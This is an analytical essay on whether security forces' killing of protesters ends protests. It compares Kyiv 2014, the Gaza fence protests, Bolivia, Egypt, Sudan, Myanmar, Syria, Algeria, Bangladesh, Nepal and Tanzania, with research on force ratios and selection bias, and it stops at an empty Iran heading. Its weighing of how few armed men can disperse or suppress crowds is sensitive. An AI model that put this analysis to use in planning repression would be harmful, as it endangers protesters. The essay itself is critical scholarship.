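Ukrainian police were on the streets in large numbers long before they used rifles. Protesters had occupied the Maidan, Kyiv's central square, after President Viktor Yanukovych backed away from an agreement with the European Union in late 2013. On the night of December 10, some 5,000 riot police and interior ministry troops tried to clear the square without firearms, and the protesters pushed them back. Clashes in January ended with the first killings of protesters. According to openDemocracy's *Will victims finally get justice for the Euromaidan killings?*, many people who had come to protest peacefully wanted revenge after the killings.

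On February 18 the authorities told the protesters to stop resisting by six in the evening. The ultimatum drew people to the square, and by evening about 7,000 police faced 30,000 protesters. There was about one officer for every four protesters, a far higher ratio than Dyer's, and some of the police were shooting. In less than 24 hours of clashes, 28 protesters and nine police officers died, but the protesters held the square. Thousands more then arrived from outside Kyiv, some of them armed.

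Early on February 20, a group of protesters with hunting carbines began firing at the police. After three officers had died and 39 had been hurt, the police retreated up Instytutska Street towards the government district, and protesters followed them. A squad from the Berkut, Ukraine's special police, then began to shoot. Prosecutors said that the squad consisted of the five men they put on trial and about two dozen others, not all of whom fired. It drove protesters away from a building above the square, killing four of them. Then a bullet killed one of the squad's men, and the worst of the shooting followed. Eleven protesters died in the first twenty minutes of the confrontation on Instytutska Street and another 36 over the next two and a half hours. None of the protesters killed was armed.

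The police shot dozens of people and lost the city centre, but the shooting does not explain the loss, because the main body of police was already leaving when the squad opened fire. A few dozen men cleared the ground around one building, and they may have kept the crowd away from the president's offices, although many protesters said later that they had only wanted to regain an old barricade. The shooters did not empty the square, and protesters kept going up the street for hours while others carried the dead and wounded back down.

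A Kyiv court gave its verdict on the five men on October 18, 2023. It had heard evidence on 48 killings and 80 attempted killings, according to Euromaidan Press' *Decade-long Euromaidan massacre trial ends with life sentence for 1 officer*. *First sentences in Ukraine over mass murder of Maidan activists* (Coynash, 2023) reports that the court sentenced Oleh Yanishevskyi, the regiment's deputy commander, to life for murder and two of his men to 15 years each. The court tried the three convicted killers in absentia because Ukraine had handed them over in a 2019 prisoner exchange. It found a fourth man guilty only of exceeding his powers and acquitted the fifth. Both sides announced appeals.

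Accounts still differ on who did the shooting that morning. A lawyer for the victims' families said that Ukrainian police had killed all 48 people, while openDemocracy attributes most of the shootings to the Kyiv Berkut. Investigators have not established who shot each of the police officers, at least four of whom were killed that day, according to the Kyiv Independent.

The prosecutors and the court also disagreed about what the squad was trying to do. The prosecutors called the shooting terrorism, meant to frighten people into giving up, and believed the orders came from above. The court rejected the terrorism charge. It described the killing as indiscriminate and without motive, and held that the day had been an armed uprising against tyranny rather than a peaceful rally. If the prosecutors are right, the government tried to frighten a crowd with a few dozen riflemen and failed. If the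 court is right, enraged men shot people without any plan to clear the square, so Kyiv is weaker evidence about what a planned attempt would have done.

On either account, the killings were a disaster for Yanukovych. The next day he agreed with opposition leaders to hold early elections and give up some of his powers, which might have kept him in office for some months. But people on the Maidan were mourning their dead, and their self-defence units threatened an armed assault if he did not resign immediately. He fled that night, and parliament removed him. The UN HRMMU (2020), the United Nations' human rights monitoring mission in Ukraine, counts 83 protesters, a journalist, a bystander and 13 law enforcement officers killed in the month up to February 20. The government had therefore killed far fewer people than died at Amritsar, over a much longer time, and had lost control of both the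 square and the country.

### The Gaza fence, 2018–2019

On March 30, 2018, Palestinians began weekly protests near the fence between Gaza and Israel. They demanded an end to Israel's blockade of Gaza and the return of Palestinian refugees to their families' former homes. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry on the protests* (2019) covers the protests through the end of 2018. Before the first one, Israel strengthened the barrier and brought in additional troops, including more than 100 sharpshooters. Between 40,000 and 50,000 people reportedly came that day. Counting only the sharpshooters, the force ratio was about as low as the lowest estimate for Amritsar, but other troops were also present.

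Soldiers killed 18 people on the first day and wounded 703 with live ammunition. On May 14, when the United States opened its embassy in Jerusalem, they killed 60 people in a crowd of 35,000 to 40,000 and shot at least 1,162. After that, 10,000 to 15,000 people came on most Fridays. On October 12, in the 29th week, about 15,000 came, and soldiers killed seven of them. By the end of the year the commission had counted 189 people killed, 183 of them by live ammunition, and about 6,100 wounded by it. Four Israelis had been injured at the protest sites and none killed, though one soldier died elsewhere during one Friday's protests.

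The shooting may have reduced the crowds. Attendance fell by more than half after May 14, but the crowds on March 30 and May 14 would probably have been unusually large anyway, because March 30 was the opening day and May 14 was both a major anniversary and the day the embassy opened. More than 10,000 people still came on most Fridays, knowing that soldiers would shoot. The protests continued almost every week until the end of 2019, about 21 months after they began.

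One reason may be that, although thousands of people were shot, the risk on any one day was fairly low. Soldiers hit about 3 per cent of those present over many hours on May 14, and about 1 per cent on October 12. By the official figures, the riflemen at Amritsar killed or wounded 8 to 30 per cent of the crowd in ten minutes, depending on how large it was. A journalist told the commission that the shooting on May 14 was slow and methodical, with a shot every few minutes, and went on for so long that it became "almost normal".

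Israel and the commission agreed that soldiers had fired, but disagreed about nearly everything else. Israel regarded the protests as closely linked to Palestinian armed groups and as cover for attacks. The day before May 14, its army said that Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, planned to send armed men among 250,000 rioters to break through the fence and carry out a massacre. The army's rules of engagement apparently allowed soldiers to use live fire as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, and snipers to shoot "main inciters" in the legs to stop a crowd from crossing. Israel's Supreme Court approved these rules in principle, without examining how soldiers applied them.

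The commission, which Israel did not allow into Israel or Gaza, considered the protests civilian in nature despite some serious violence. It investigated one case on May 14 in which a man near the crowd fired a rifle towards Israel, and soldiers killed 21 people in response. It found that 29 of the 189 dead belonged to armed groups and could not determine the status of 18 others. But the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the independent international Commission of inquiry* concluded that soldiers had killed and gravely injured civilians who were neither taking part in hostilities nor posing an imminent threat to life. Israel's acting foreign minister, Israel Katz, rejected the report as hostile and biased.

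This disagreement is partly about whether the violence was selective. If soldiers shot only people leading attempts to cross the fence, others could stay safe by keeping back. But the commission described people shot while standing 300 metres from the fence, including a cyclist who was watching and a boy handing out sandwiches. Keeping back therefore did not guarantee their safety, though people could still stay at home on Fridays, as most of Gaza's two million people did.

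Israel achieved its immediate aim of stopping large numbers of people from crossing. The commission describes small crossings, of two people in one incident on May 14 and about twenty on October 12. But this was easier than dispersing a crowd in a capital. The soldiers did not need to clear the protest camps, which stood 700 to 1,000 metres from the fence, and could leave the crowd where it was as long as it did not advance. In a capital, protesters are already among the ministries, and the longer they stay, the more they may persuade officials and soldiers that the government is finished.

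Because of the fence, the soldiers also seldom came face to face with the protesters, who belonged to a different nation. Both the separation and the difference in nationality made the protesters less likely to talk the soldiers into defecting. Israel also did not need the protesters back at work the next week, unlike a government that shoots people in its own capital.

### Why the results differed

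| Case | Who fired | Dispersal | Suppression | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amritsar, 1919 | 50 riflemen | Yes, in about ten minutes | Punjab became quiet under martial law; a national movement followed in 1920 | Yes, until 1947, with a much larger apparatus |
| Gwangju, 1980 | Number unknown; units from several airborne brigades, then a much larger force | Not until the larger force came | Yes, for almost seven years | Yes, until 1987 |
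| Kyiv, February 20, 2014 | Part of a squad of about 30 | Only around one building | No | No |
| Gaza fence, 2018–2019 | Number unknown; more than 100 sharpshooters and other troops | No, but few people crossed | No, the protests lasted about 21 months | Not at stake |

Open exits make it easier to empty a place, but they also leave more people alive and free to organise. At Amritsar, the lack of exits raised the death toll. In Kyiv, on the night of February 18, armed men who worked with the police blocked the way out of the Maidan and killed a journalist, so a frightened protester might well have felt safer staying with the crowd. At the Gaza fence, protesters had open ground behind them, so they could retreat from the shooting and return the following week.

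Reserves matter more after the first crowd has gone. Dyer's riflemen were nearly out of ammunition when they marched away, and could have done little if a second crowd had gathered across the city that evening. None did, and martial law soon gave the authorities other ways to keep people off the streets. In Gwangju people came back, and the army needed a much larger force to deal with them. In Kyiv the government's reserves were retreating while thousands more protesters were arriving, so thirty men could only hold part of a street for a morning.

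It is harder to judge how much depended on the politicians' nerve. Chun had troops who were willing to go back into a city that had driven them out, whereas Yanukovych had just watched his police run away. Yanukovych looks timid by comparison, but a braver president in his position might only have been captured. Nerve was also not enough in Gaza, where Israel's government kept its soldiers shooting for months despite heavy criticism abroad, and the protesters kept coming.

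The most important difference was probably whether people could regroup. Many in the Bagh were strangers to one another who had come for an afternoon. The protesters in Kyiv had spent three months building barricades, kitchens and self-defence units, those in Gaza had camps and a weekly protest day, and those in Gwangju had neighbours who were as angry as they were. Four cases are too few to be sure of this, especially since the protesters in Gwangju and some of those in Kyiv also had guns. Small forces may also have succeeded more often than this list suggests, because it includes only famous cases. If fifty policemen fired on a crowd in a provincial town and everyone went home for good, few people elsewhere would have heard of it.

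## How often does killing protesters end a protest, and for how long?

Counting all the deaths in one country brings in cases beyond the famous massacres. *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?* (Bjork-James 2024) uses a database of nearly all the deaths in political conflict in Bolivia since elected government returned in 1982. It analyzes the 48 events in which at least three people died, the last of them in 2019.

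Soldiers or police killed people in 28 of these events. Bjork-James read news reports and scholarly accounts and judged whether the protesters had got what they wanted. They won in 13 cases, lost in 10 and had a mixed result in one, while four had no clear outcome. Without those four cases, the protesters' success rate was 57 or 58 per cent, depending on how one treats the mixed result. Across all 28, it was about half.

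The best-known success for protesters is the "Gas War" of 2003, a wave of road blockades against privatising Bolivia's gas. Soldiers killed 53 civilians between October 9 and 16. Protesters rebuilt the blockades day after day, the vice-president distanced himself from the government, and President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada fled the country on October 17.

A clash three months earlier falls outside the 48 because only one person died, but it shows that a modest force could seize a site and then fail to hold it. The government sent 350 police and soldiers to Santa Rosa del Sara, a town of 4,000 where residents had shut off a gas pipeline. The troops seized the valve, and then some 1,500 residents with sticks and stones confronted them, outnumbering them about four to one. The troops used tear gas and live ammunition and killed a man. This made the crowd angrier, and the residents took the valve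 back. The next day the regional government agreed to pay for road upgrades.

In Bolivia, protesters won six of the eleven decisive cases in which no soldier or police officer died, and seven of the twelve in which at least one did. Every success involved some physical resistance, such as barricades or stone-throwing. This doesn't fit well with the view of many scholars of nonviolent protest, who expect repression to backfire mainly when protesters do not fight back. Bjork-James thinks the outcome depended on how hard the protesters were to disperse; if a government shoots people and still cannot reopen the road, everyone can see that it is not in control.

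Killing did work against small armed groups, whose deaths caused little outrage, and in conflicts where both the government's supporters and its opponents had mobilised. In November 2019 Evo Morales resigned as president after mass protests, a police mutiny and pressure from the army. Within days, security forces killed ten of his supporters at Sacaba and eleven at Senkata, and the campaign for his return collapsed. His party won back the presidency in an election less than a year later. Bjork-James derived both exceptions from the same cases he used to test them, so they need testing on other cases.

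The headline figure also depends heavily on a few years. By the dates Bjork-James gives, nine of the thirteen wins fell between 2000 and 2004, during a wave of protest against the government's economic policies. No movement that suffered killings by the state lost in those years. In all the other years, protesters won four times and lost ten. A Bolivian government's chance of defeating a protest movement by killing seems to have depended a great deal on when it tried.

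The stakes were also not always high. One win was the resignation of a town's mayor, which is much easier to concede than the presidency. Bolivia's presidents also faced elections, and politicians of every party had disowned the massacres of the military dictatorship. A dictator who expects to be killed if he loses power might keep shooting protesters for longer.

Bjork-James recorded who won each confrontation, but not how long the losers stopped protesting. Coca growers resisting the destruction of their crops lost deadly confrontations in 1995, 1997 and 1998. After two or three years of suppression, they won concessions in 2001, 2002 and 2003, and Morales, who had led their unions, won the presidency in 2005.

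### Massacres in other countries

Bjork-James cites a study by Ronald Francisco of what happened after 31 massacres of protesters in undemocratic countries. Even more people joined the protests that followed, but further repression could still deter them. If that is generally true, a ruler who shoots protesters once and cannot do it again may be worse off than one who never shot. A very small force could leave a ruler in that position, because it might be able to carry out the first massacre but not suppress the crowds that came afterwards in several cities.

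*Explaining political jiu-jitsu* (Sutton, Butcher and Svensson, 2014) examines when killing leads to more protest. It combines records of extreme government violence against unarmed protesters from 1989 to 2011 with NAVCO, a dataset of violent and nonviolent campaigns. Killing was more likely to increase protest, and to make members of the security forces defect, if a campaign organisation already existed. Prior organisation made no difference to the reaction abroad. Among established campaigns, those with their own media were more likely to see both more protest at home and repercussions abroad.

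This agrees with the contrast between the strangers who fled at Amritsar and the protesters in Kyiv who had spent months organising. But people may build strong organisations where they are already very angry, or where the government is too weak to stop them, and that anger or weakness, rather than the organisation, could explain why killing fails there. Protests can also grow after a massacre and still not achieve their aims.

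*The Singularity of State Repression* (Anisin 2024) covers 171 massacres of protesters since the nineteenth century. Anisin assigns 96 to a "protest massacre" pathway, 20 to politicide or genocide, and 53 to civil war. Almost a third of the massacres therefore belong to civil wars, so shooting protesters may lead to something worse for a ruler than a bigger demonstration. That share isn't the probability that a massacre will start a war, because Anisin counts massacres rather than countries, and Myanmar and Syria each account for several. The dataset also includes only massacres, so we can't use it to tell how the same protests would have ended if nobody had fired.

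In *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (2018), Perkoski and Chenoweth examined 308 campaigns between 1955 and 2013 that sought to overthrow a government, secede or expel a foreign power. Government forces carried out a mass killing, which they define as the intentional killing of at least 1,000 civilians in one sustained event, during 132 of the campaigns (43 per cent). The rate was 68 per cent for violent campaigns and 23 per cent for nonviolent ones.

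Perkoski and Chenoweth then looked for what best predicted mass killing, fitting their models to campaigns from 1970 to 1999 and testing them on those from 2000 to 2013. The most useful predictor was a mass killing in the same country in the previous five years. They suggest that a ruler who has done it before is less uncertain about whether his troops will obey. In nonviolent campaigns where members of the armed forces defected, the odds of mass killing were up to 88 per cent lower.

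Cause and effect could be reversed in some of these relationships. Soldiers may defect because their officers have not yet made them kill anyone, and protesters may take up arms because the government has been killing them. The threshold also excludes nearly every case in which a small force did the shooting. By official figures, Amritsar, Andijan and Kyiv had fewer than 1,000 deaths combined. Most importantly, the study does not show how many campaigns were ended by mass killing, only which campaigns are likely to suffer it.

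### Are protest movements failing more often?

Nonviolent movements seem to have become less successful. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth argued in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that such campaigns had become more popular than ever over the previous decade, but that their effectiveness had begun to fall even before the pandemic. Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, says that about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have been defeated.

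That is a long way from Bolivia's 57 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the Bolivian protesters wanted a policy changed, and their government could give way and remain in office. The 90 per cent also depends heavily on what counts as a defeat and when the outcome is judged. Sudan's protesters, for example, helped bring down a dictator in 2019, but a coup in 2021 overthrew the government that replaced him.

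The decline may have causes other than shooting becoming more effective. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) describes elected leaders who have borrowed administrative and preemptive repression from autocrats, making protest harder to organise. A movement can lose this way without ever being shot at. The Peace Science Digest, summarising an article by Chenoweth, mentions two other causes. More movements now contain people who destroy property or fight in the streets, and governments have become better at keeping their security forces from defecting. The first is hard to reconcile with Bolivia, where fighting back did not seem to lower the protesters' chances. If the second is true, rulers have been solving the problem of unwilling enforcers without new weapons.

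The older success rates are also disputed. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) found that nonviolent campaigns had been far more successful than violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein reanalysed the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) and found no clear basis for a large advantage, partly because the estimates were unstable. They stress that this does not show that nonviolence backfires. The average effect of a movement's methods is still hard to estimate after fifteen years of work, so a single percentage for the effect of killing deserves little trust.

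### Which protests do governments fire on?

Some governments shoot protesters because they expect to win easily, and others because they are about to fall. Either reason can distort the success rate researchers measure.

This example uses 200 invented protests, 100 weak and 100 strong. Shooting would end 80 of the weak protests and 20 of the strong ones. The four rows below all assume this effect and differ only in which protests the soldiers fire on.

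| What governments do | Weak protests they fire on | Strong protests they fire on | Protests that end | Measured success of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on every protest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Fire mostly when they expect to win | 80 | 20 | 68 | 68% |
| Fire mostly when they are in danger | 20 | 80 | 32 | 32% |
| Fire on every protest, but fear stops 60 weak ones from forming | 40 | 100 | 52 | 37% |

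In the last row, the fear of being shot prevents 60 protests. Researchers cannot count these successes for the government because the protests never happened, so shooting looks like a failure.

Comparing these protests with ones that the soldiers left alone can be even more misleading. Suppose that 60 of the 100 weak protests and 10 of the strong ones would have ended without any shooting, so that shooting makes both kinds more likely to end. If governments fire mostly when they are in danger, 32 per cent of the protests they fire on end, against 50 per cent of those they leave alone, because most of the protests left alone are weak. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that shooting prolongs protests.

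Real governments appear to kill protesters both when a protest is strong and when they trust their troops to shoot. Perkoski and Chenoweth describe the common view that mass killing is a last resort for capable rulers whose survival is threatened, which would mean that many protests in the data were already strong. Their finding that rulers who have killed recently tend to do so again may mean that governments also shoot when they are confident of their troops. A list of deadly crackdowns would then leave out cases where troops refused to shoot. In Belgrade in October 2000, for example, police and soldiers disobeyed orders to fire on the crowds that brought down Slobodan Milošević, so the list would omit what was arguably a failed crackdown.

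Lists of campaigns can also miss protests that soldiers crush on the first afternoon, because these may never grow into campaigns. Sutton and colleagues identified a selection effect in NAVCO, and stressed that the results of killing depend heavily on how well protesters are organised. A dataset made up mainly of organised campaigns will therefore tend to make killing look less effective than it is. Bjork-James largely avoids this problem by building his list from deaths instead of campaigns, but he cannot count the Bolivians who stayed at home because they remembered the dictatorship.

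My guess would be a poor substitute for data, and the biases may not cancel out. But the protests missing from the record, whether deterred or quickly crushed, are mostly ones in which the government got its way.

### How long the streets stayed empty

The studies mostly record who won the confrontation. Measuring how long suppression lasts requires following individual countries for years, and it is too early to do that for governments that have killed protesters since 2024, such as those of Iran, Tanzania, Bangladesh and Nepal. More time has passed in Egypt, Sudan, Myanmar and Syria, where the results differ widely.

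In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood. His supporters set up two protest camps in greater Cairo, and on August 14 the security forces cleared both. Human Rights Watch documented at least 817 deaths at the larger one, in Rabaa al-Adawiya Square. The square was empty by that night, but there were large marches two days later, and police kept killing demonstrators through the autumn and winter.

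Egypt's new rulers meanwhile banned the Brotherhood, made it a crime to protest without notifying the police, and arrested tens of thousands of people. Over the next two years the marches shrank to small, brief gatherings. Scattered protests broke out in September 2019, and the police responded with another wave of arrests. Egypt has not had a sustained mass movement since Rabaa, so suppression has lasted for more than a decade.

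It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the shooting. The arrests removed most of the people who could have organised another movement, and many Egyptians were glad to see the Brotherhood go. Perkoski and Chenoweth note that a popular campaign against Morsi had prepared the way for the coup. Egypt in 2013 therefore resembles Bolivia in November 2019, where each side had its own crowds and killing one side's supporters did not turn the other side against the government.

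Sudan's generals tried something similar six years later and failed within a month. Protesters had camped outside army headquarters in Khartoum since April 2019, first to demand the removal of the dictator Omar al-Bashir and then, after the army removed him, to demand civilian rule. On the morning of June 3, security forces led by the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces stormed the camp. A doctors' committee counted more than 100 dead. The authorities gave lower figures and cut off most internet access.

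Protesters did not re-establish the camp, but they continued to mobilise. A general strike closed much of Khartoum the following week, and on June 30, 27 days after the massacre, huge crowds marched in cities across the country. Neighbourhood committees had publicised the marches by leaflet, text message and word of mouth. In August the generals signed an agreement to share power with civilians. We would expect this from Sutton and colleagues' results, since the movement's organisation existed before the killing and did not depend on the camp or the internet. Foreign governments were also pressing the generals to settle, so organisation was not the only reason for the agreement.

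The protesters won only part of what they wanted. The generals who commanded the forces in Khartoum kept their posts, and in October 2021 they seized full power. Protests resumed at once and went on for more than a year, although security forces killed over 100 people. Ending one sit-in had not given the generals lasting control, and in April 2023 the army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war with each other.

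In Myanmar, killing protesters ended the mass demonstrations, but a war followed. The army seized power on February 1, 2021, and within weeks hundreds of thousands of people were marching and a general strike had shut down much of the economy. Soldiers and police shot at protesters more and more often. A UN envoy reported 38 deaths on March 3, and security forces killed around 100 people on March 27. By early summer, most protests were quick gatherings that broke up before soldiers arrived.

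The army had stopped the mass protests in Yangon's squares, but by then many young people had left the cities to train with ethnic armies that had fought the central government for decades. In September 2021 a shadow government declared a "defensive war", and over the next three years the army lost control of much of the country.

Myanmar's rulers had reason to expect that killing protesters in 2021 would end the protests. In 1988 the army had killed thousands of protesters, by many estimates, and there were no more protests on a similar scale until those led by monks in 2007. The army crushed those too, and the next nationwide mass movement didn't come until 2021. This time the killings led to civil war. The people marching in 2021 had grown up during a decade of partial democracy, and may have felt that they had more to lose.

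Syria's protests began smaller but also grew after security forces killed protesters. In March 2011 people in the southern city of Daraa protested over the detention and torture of boys who had written slogans on a wall. Security forces shot several protesters dead. Larger crowds came to the funerals, security forces shot at them too, and protests spread to other cities. At the end of April the army surrounded Daraa with tanks, cut off its electricity and telephones, and searched it for more than a week. This restored the government's control of the city for a time, but by then protests could continue elsewhere without Daraa.

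Perkoski and Chenoweth cite reports that 2,019 people died in Syria between March and August 2011, while the movement was still mainly nonviolent. Up to 3,144 died in the next five months, and 8,195 in the five months after that, when both sides were fighting with weapons. By the end, the government was killing about five times as many people a month as at the start, yet it was further from suppressing the uprising. The rise in deaths reflects the war as well as any deliberate policy, so it can't show that each extra killing made things worse, but it is hard to argue that the government failed because it killed too few people.

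Kalyvas's exception for dictators without an armed rival helps explain the difference between these countries. Egypt's Islamists had no army to join, apart from an insurgency in the distant Sinai, so most of them could only go home or go to prison. In Myanmar people could join an existing rebel army, and in Syria defecting soldiers soon formed a new one. A force that is good at dispersing crowds may be nearly useless against people who no longer gather in them. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and a large movement may itself make armed resistance possible.

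### What people remember after twenty years

A massacre may also affect people who were children or not yet born when it happened. Some studies find that it keeps them from protesting, and others that it gives them a reason to protest. In *Ghosts of the Black Decade*, Kilavuz, Grewal and Kubinec argue that both effects occur, at different stages of the same movement.

At least 100,000 people died in Algeria's civil war in the 1990s. In February 2019 the ailing president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, sought a fifth term, and millions of people protested. His prime minister tried to discourage them by recalling the war, warning, "I remember 1991, it was like today." Bouteflika resigned in April, but the protests, known as the Hirak, continued until the Covid-19 pandemic reached Algeria in March 2020.

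Kilavuz and colleagues counted 343 massacres with at least ten deaths during the war and recorded in which of Algeria's 48 provinces each took place. From April 2019 to February 2020, they surveyed 18,679 Algerians online, asking whether they had protested and what they thought the army would do. During the first months, about 60 per cent of respondents said they had joined a protest. In provinces with many massacres, the figure was about two percentage points lower, and respondents were more likely to expect repression.

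From about August 2019 the government began arresting opposition figures and protesters, and the crowds shrank. In the later months only about 18 per cent of respondents said they had protested in the past month. By then people in the hardest-hit provinces were more likely to protest than people elsewhere, at about 20 per cent against 15. They were also more hostile to the political system and much more likely to have lost a relative or friend in the war. The paper's conclusion is that violence in the 1990s produced fewer but more committed protesters in 2019.

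The first effect, two points off 60, would hardly change the look of a demonstration. It suggests that after twenty years either most of the fear had gone or nearly everyone shared it. If the whole country was afraid, a comparison between provinces would miss most of the effect. Fear may well have been that widespread in 2011, when Algeria saw little of the Arab Spring and observers attributed this partly to memories of the war.

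There are other reasons for caution. The researchers recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements, and 57 per cent claimed to have protested, probably well above the national rate. The survey added new people over time, so it does not directly show that the same individuals kept marching. The provinces with the most massacres had also voted more heavily for the Islamist party whose cancelled victory started the war, and although the researchers adjusted for this, other differences may remain. The killings were also not a crackdown on protest, since both sides massacred civilians and the sources openly blamed the government for only 26 of the 1,079 recorded violent incidents.

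Studies of other countries suggest that fear lasts as long as people think the same thing could happen to them again. Kilavuz and colleagues cite research on Ukraine by Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov, who found that communities hit hard by Stalin's famine were slow to express dissent while Soviet power seemed secure, but mobilised when it weakened, during the German occupation and again when the Soviet Union collapsed. They had apparently kept their grievance and waited until it was safe to act on it.

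The Syrian army killed thousands of people in Hama in 1982, and the city stayed quiet for 29 years. In early June 2011 security forces shot dozens of protesters there, and a month later the city held some of the largest demonstrations in Syria. On July 31 the government sent in tanks again.

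## Why did some governments that killed protesters in 2024–2026 survive and others fall?

Between July 2024 and January 2026, security forces in Bangladesh, Nepal, Tanzania and Iran all shot protesters. Bangladesh's prime minister fled the country about three weeks after the first deaths, and Nepal's resigned after one day. The governments of Tanzania and Iran stayed in power. If survival depends on obedience, the two governments that fell should be the ones whose forces refused to keep shooting, whereas if it depends on numbers, they should be the ones whose forces were loyal but too small for the crowds they faced.

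### Bangladesh, July–August 2024

The protests in Bangladesh began over a court ruling that reserved 30 per cent of government jobs for descendants of people who fought for independence in 1971. OHCHR's *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025) is the fullest account of the crackdown. It draws on more than 230 interviews with victims and witnesses and 36 with officials and politicians, some of whom attended the meetings where the government planned its response.

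The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, seems to have believed that a show of ruthlessness would end the protests. According to a former senior official, she thought that if the government deployed its "heavy units", only jihadists would stay on the streets and the other protesters would go home. But at least six people died on July 16, and footage of one of the killings brought out more students. From July 18 the security forces fired rifles and shotguns at crowds in many parts of the country, but people continued to protest.

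On the evening of July 19 Hasina ordered a national curfew and sent in 27,000 soldiers. They joined the police, all 15 battalions of the paramilitary Rapid Action Battalion, and nearly 4,000 border guards in 58 places. Over the next two days the combined force reopened the highway between Dhaka and the port of Chattogram, killing and wounding scores of people. The police and the Rapid Action Battalion did the shooting there, while the soldiers' presence protected them from the crowd. A former official told OHCHR that the army's main role was to "boost the courage" of the forces in front.

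The street protests ebbed while the security forces raided housing blocks at night. They reported 11,702 arrests in all. But the protests resumed in early August, and this time people demanded that Hasina resign. On August 3, junior officers told the army chief at a large meeting that they did not want to shoot protesters. Some officers reportedly also feared losing the chance to serve in United Nations peacekeeping missions, which exclude people suspected of human rights violations.

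Protesters had called a march on central Dhaka for August 5. The night before, the army chief and other commanders assured Hasina they could hold the city. The army and the border guards were to block the roads while the police dealt with the crowds. In the morning hundreds of thousands marched, and the soldiers and border guards mostly let them through. One official said that 10,000 to 15,000 people an hour were passing entry points that the border guards were supposed to control.

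The police kept shooting, and close to 400 people died that day, more than on any other. Late that morning, the army chief told Hasina that he could not keep the marchers from her residence. At about 2 p.m., a helicopter flew her out of Dhaka.

Hasina had policemen firing in many parts of the capital and still lost power, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a ruler needs only one unit willing to kill. Yet a very small unit could still clear a street while the government was losing control of the capital. That same morning, about twenty soldiers faced several hundred peaceful protesters at the Jamuna Future Park shopping centre. They shot a man in the head, fired 20 to 25 rounds by witnesses' estimates, and beat people with sticks until the crowd dispersed.

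OHCHR estimates that as many as 1,400 people died between July 15 and August 5. The health ministry had recorded 841 deaths. OHCHR combined the ministry's data with lists from other organisations and removed duplicates, but did not verify each death. The total also includes some people whom protesters killed. The police reported 44 dead officers, according to UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025), though some died after Hasina had gone. Of 130 bodies that forensic doctors in Dhaka examined, 78 per cent had wounds from firearms typical of the security forces.

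The government also cut off the internet completely from July 18 to July 23, and again on the morning of August 5. The first blackout may have helped to quiet the streets, but the curfew, the shooting and the arrests happened during the same days. Long blackouts are also expensive for a government that wants to keep its country working. One business group put the losses from the first at 10 billion dollars, and business leaders complained to Hasina in person the day before service began to return.

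### Nepal, September 2025

International IDEA's *Nepal* (2025) identifies the Nepali government's ban on 26 social media platforms as the trigger for protests that were also about corruption and nepotism. On September 8, young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Seventeen people died of gunshot wounds outside the building, and two more died in police action in the eastern town of Itahari, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Nepal* (2026).

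It isn't clear that anyone in Nepal had decided to break the protest by killing. A commission led by a former judge, Gauri Bahadur Karki, recommended investigating the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, his home minister and his police chief for negligence and carelessness, mainly because the firing went on for more than four hours and nobody tried to stop it (The Kathmandu Post, *Karki commission's recommendations on the Gen Z protests explained in 10 points*, 2026). Critics have called the commission one-sided, and ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, points out that it avoided investigating the violence of the second day. But if the commission's main finding is right, Nepal is a poor test of what a government can do when it has decided to shoot.

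The government lifted the ban that evening, but the next day crowds across the country burned parliament, the supreme court, police stations and politicians' homes, and Oli resigned. At least 76 people died over the two days. On the second day, both security forces and protesters killed people, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Publish Reports on Violent Crackdowns on Protests* (2026).

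The army's role is the least understood. Nepali Times' *NHRC report delves into 9 September riots* reports that the national human rights commission questioned why the army mobilised so late and noted that it had failed to protect the main institutions of the state. Soldiers took over security that night, and Kathmandu was largely calm under curfew the next day. The army could evidently control the streets once Oli had resigned, although by then the protesters had less reason to fight. Public evidence doesn't establish whether the generals refused to defend him, waited to see who would win, or received no clear order before he resigned.

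### Tanzania, October 2025

Tanzania held elections on October 29, 2025, after the authorities had disqualified the two leading opposition candidates. Protests broke out in several cities on election day, and the government imposed a 6 p.m. curfew and shut down the internet. Security forces shot protesters and also people who were not protesting, according to Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania* (2026). Witnesses in Mwanza, the second-largest city, told reporters for DW's *Tanzania* (2026) that security forces had executed unarmed civilians and that soldiers had later removed the bodies.

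President Samia Suluhu Hassan began a new term within days, after winning about 98 per cent of the vote by the official count. Activists called for more demonstrations on December 9. Police and soldiers patrolled the cities that day, and few people came out. No large unit is known to have refused orders, but with the internet off and the government denying everything, a small mutiny could have gone unreported.

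Tanzania had no official death toll for almost six months, until a commission appointed by the president reported 518 deaths in April 2026, most of them from gunshots. The number of civilians among the dead is uncertain. The Citizen's *Commission* gives 505, while RANE's *Tanzania government-backed inquiry finds 518 died of unnatural causes in election-related violence* (2026) gives 502 civilians and 16 members of the security forces, which add up to 518.

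The main opposition party, Chadema, called the report a cover-up. The commission named no perpetrators, according to DW's *Tanzania's opposition criticizes 'whitewashing' of violence* (2026), and its chairman conceded that the count might not be conclusive. The count covered deaths in 11 of the country's more than 30 regions, and the full report had not appeared when Human Rights Watch's *Missed Opportunity on Tanzania Election Violence* (2026) came out in May. According to DW, a leaked police document from Mwanza lists 68 dead civilians, and hundreds of people are still missing. The commission had an obvious interest in a low number, so 518 is best read as a minimum.

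### Iran, January 2026

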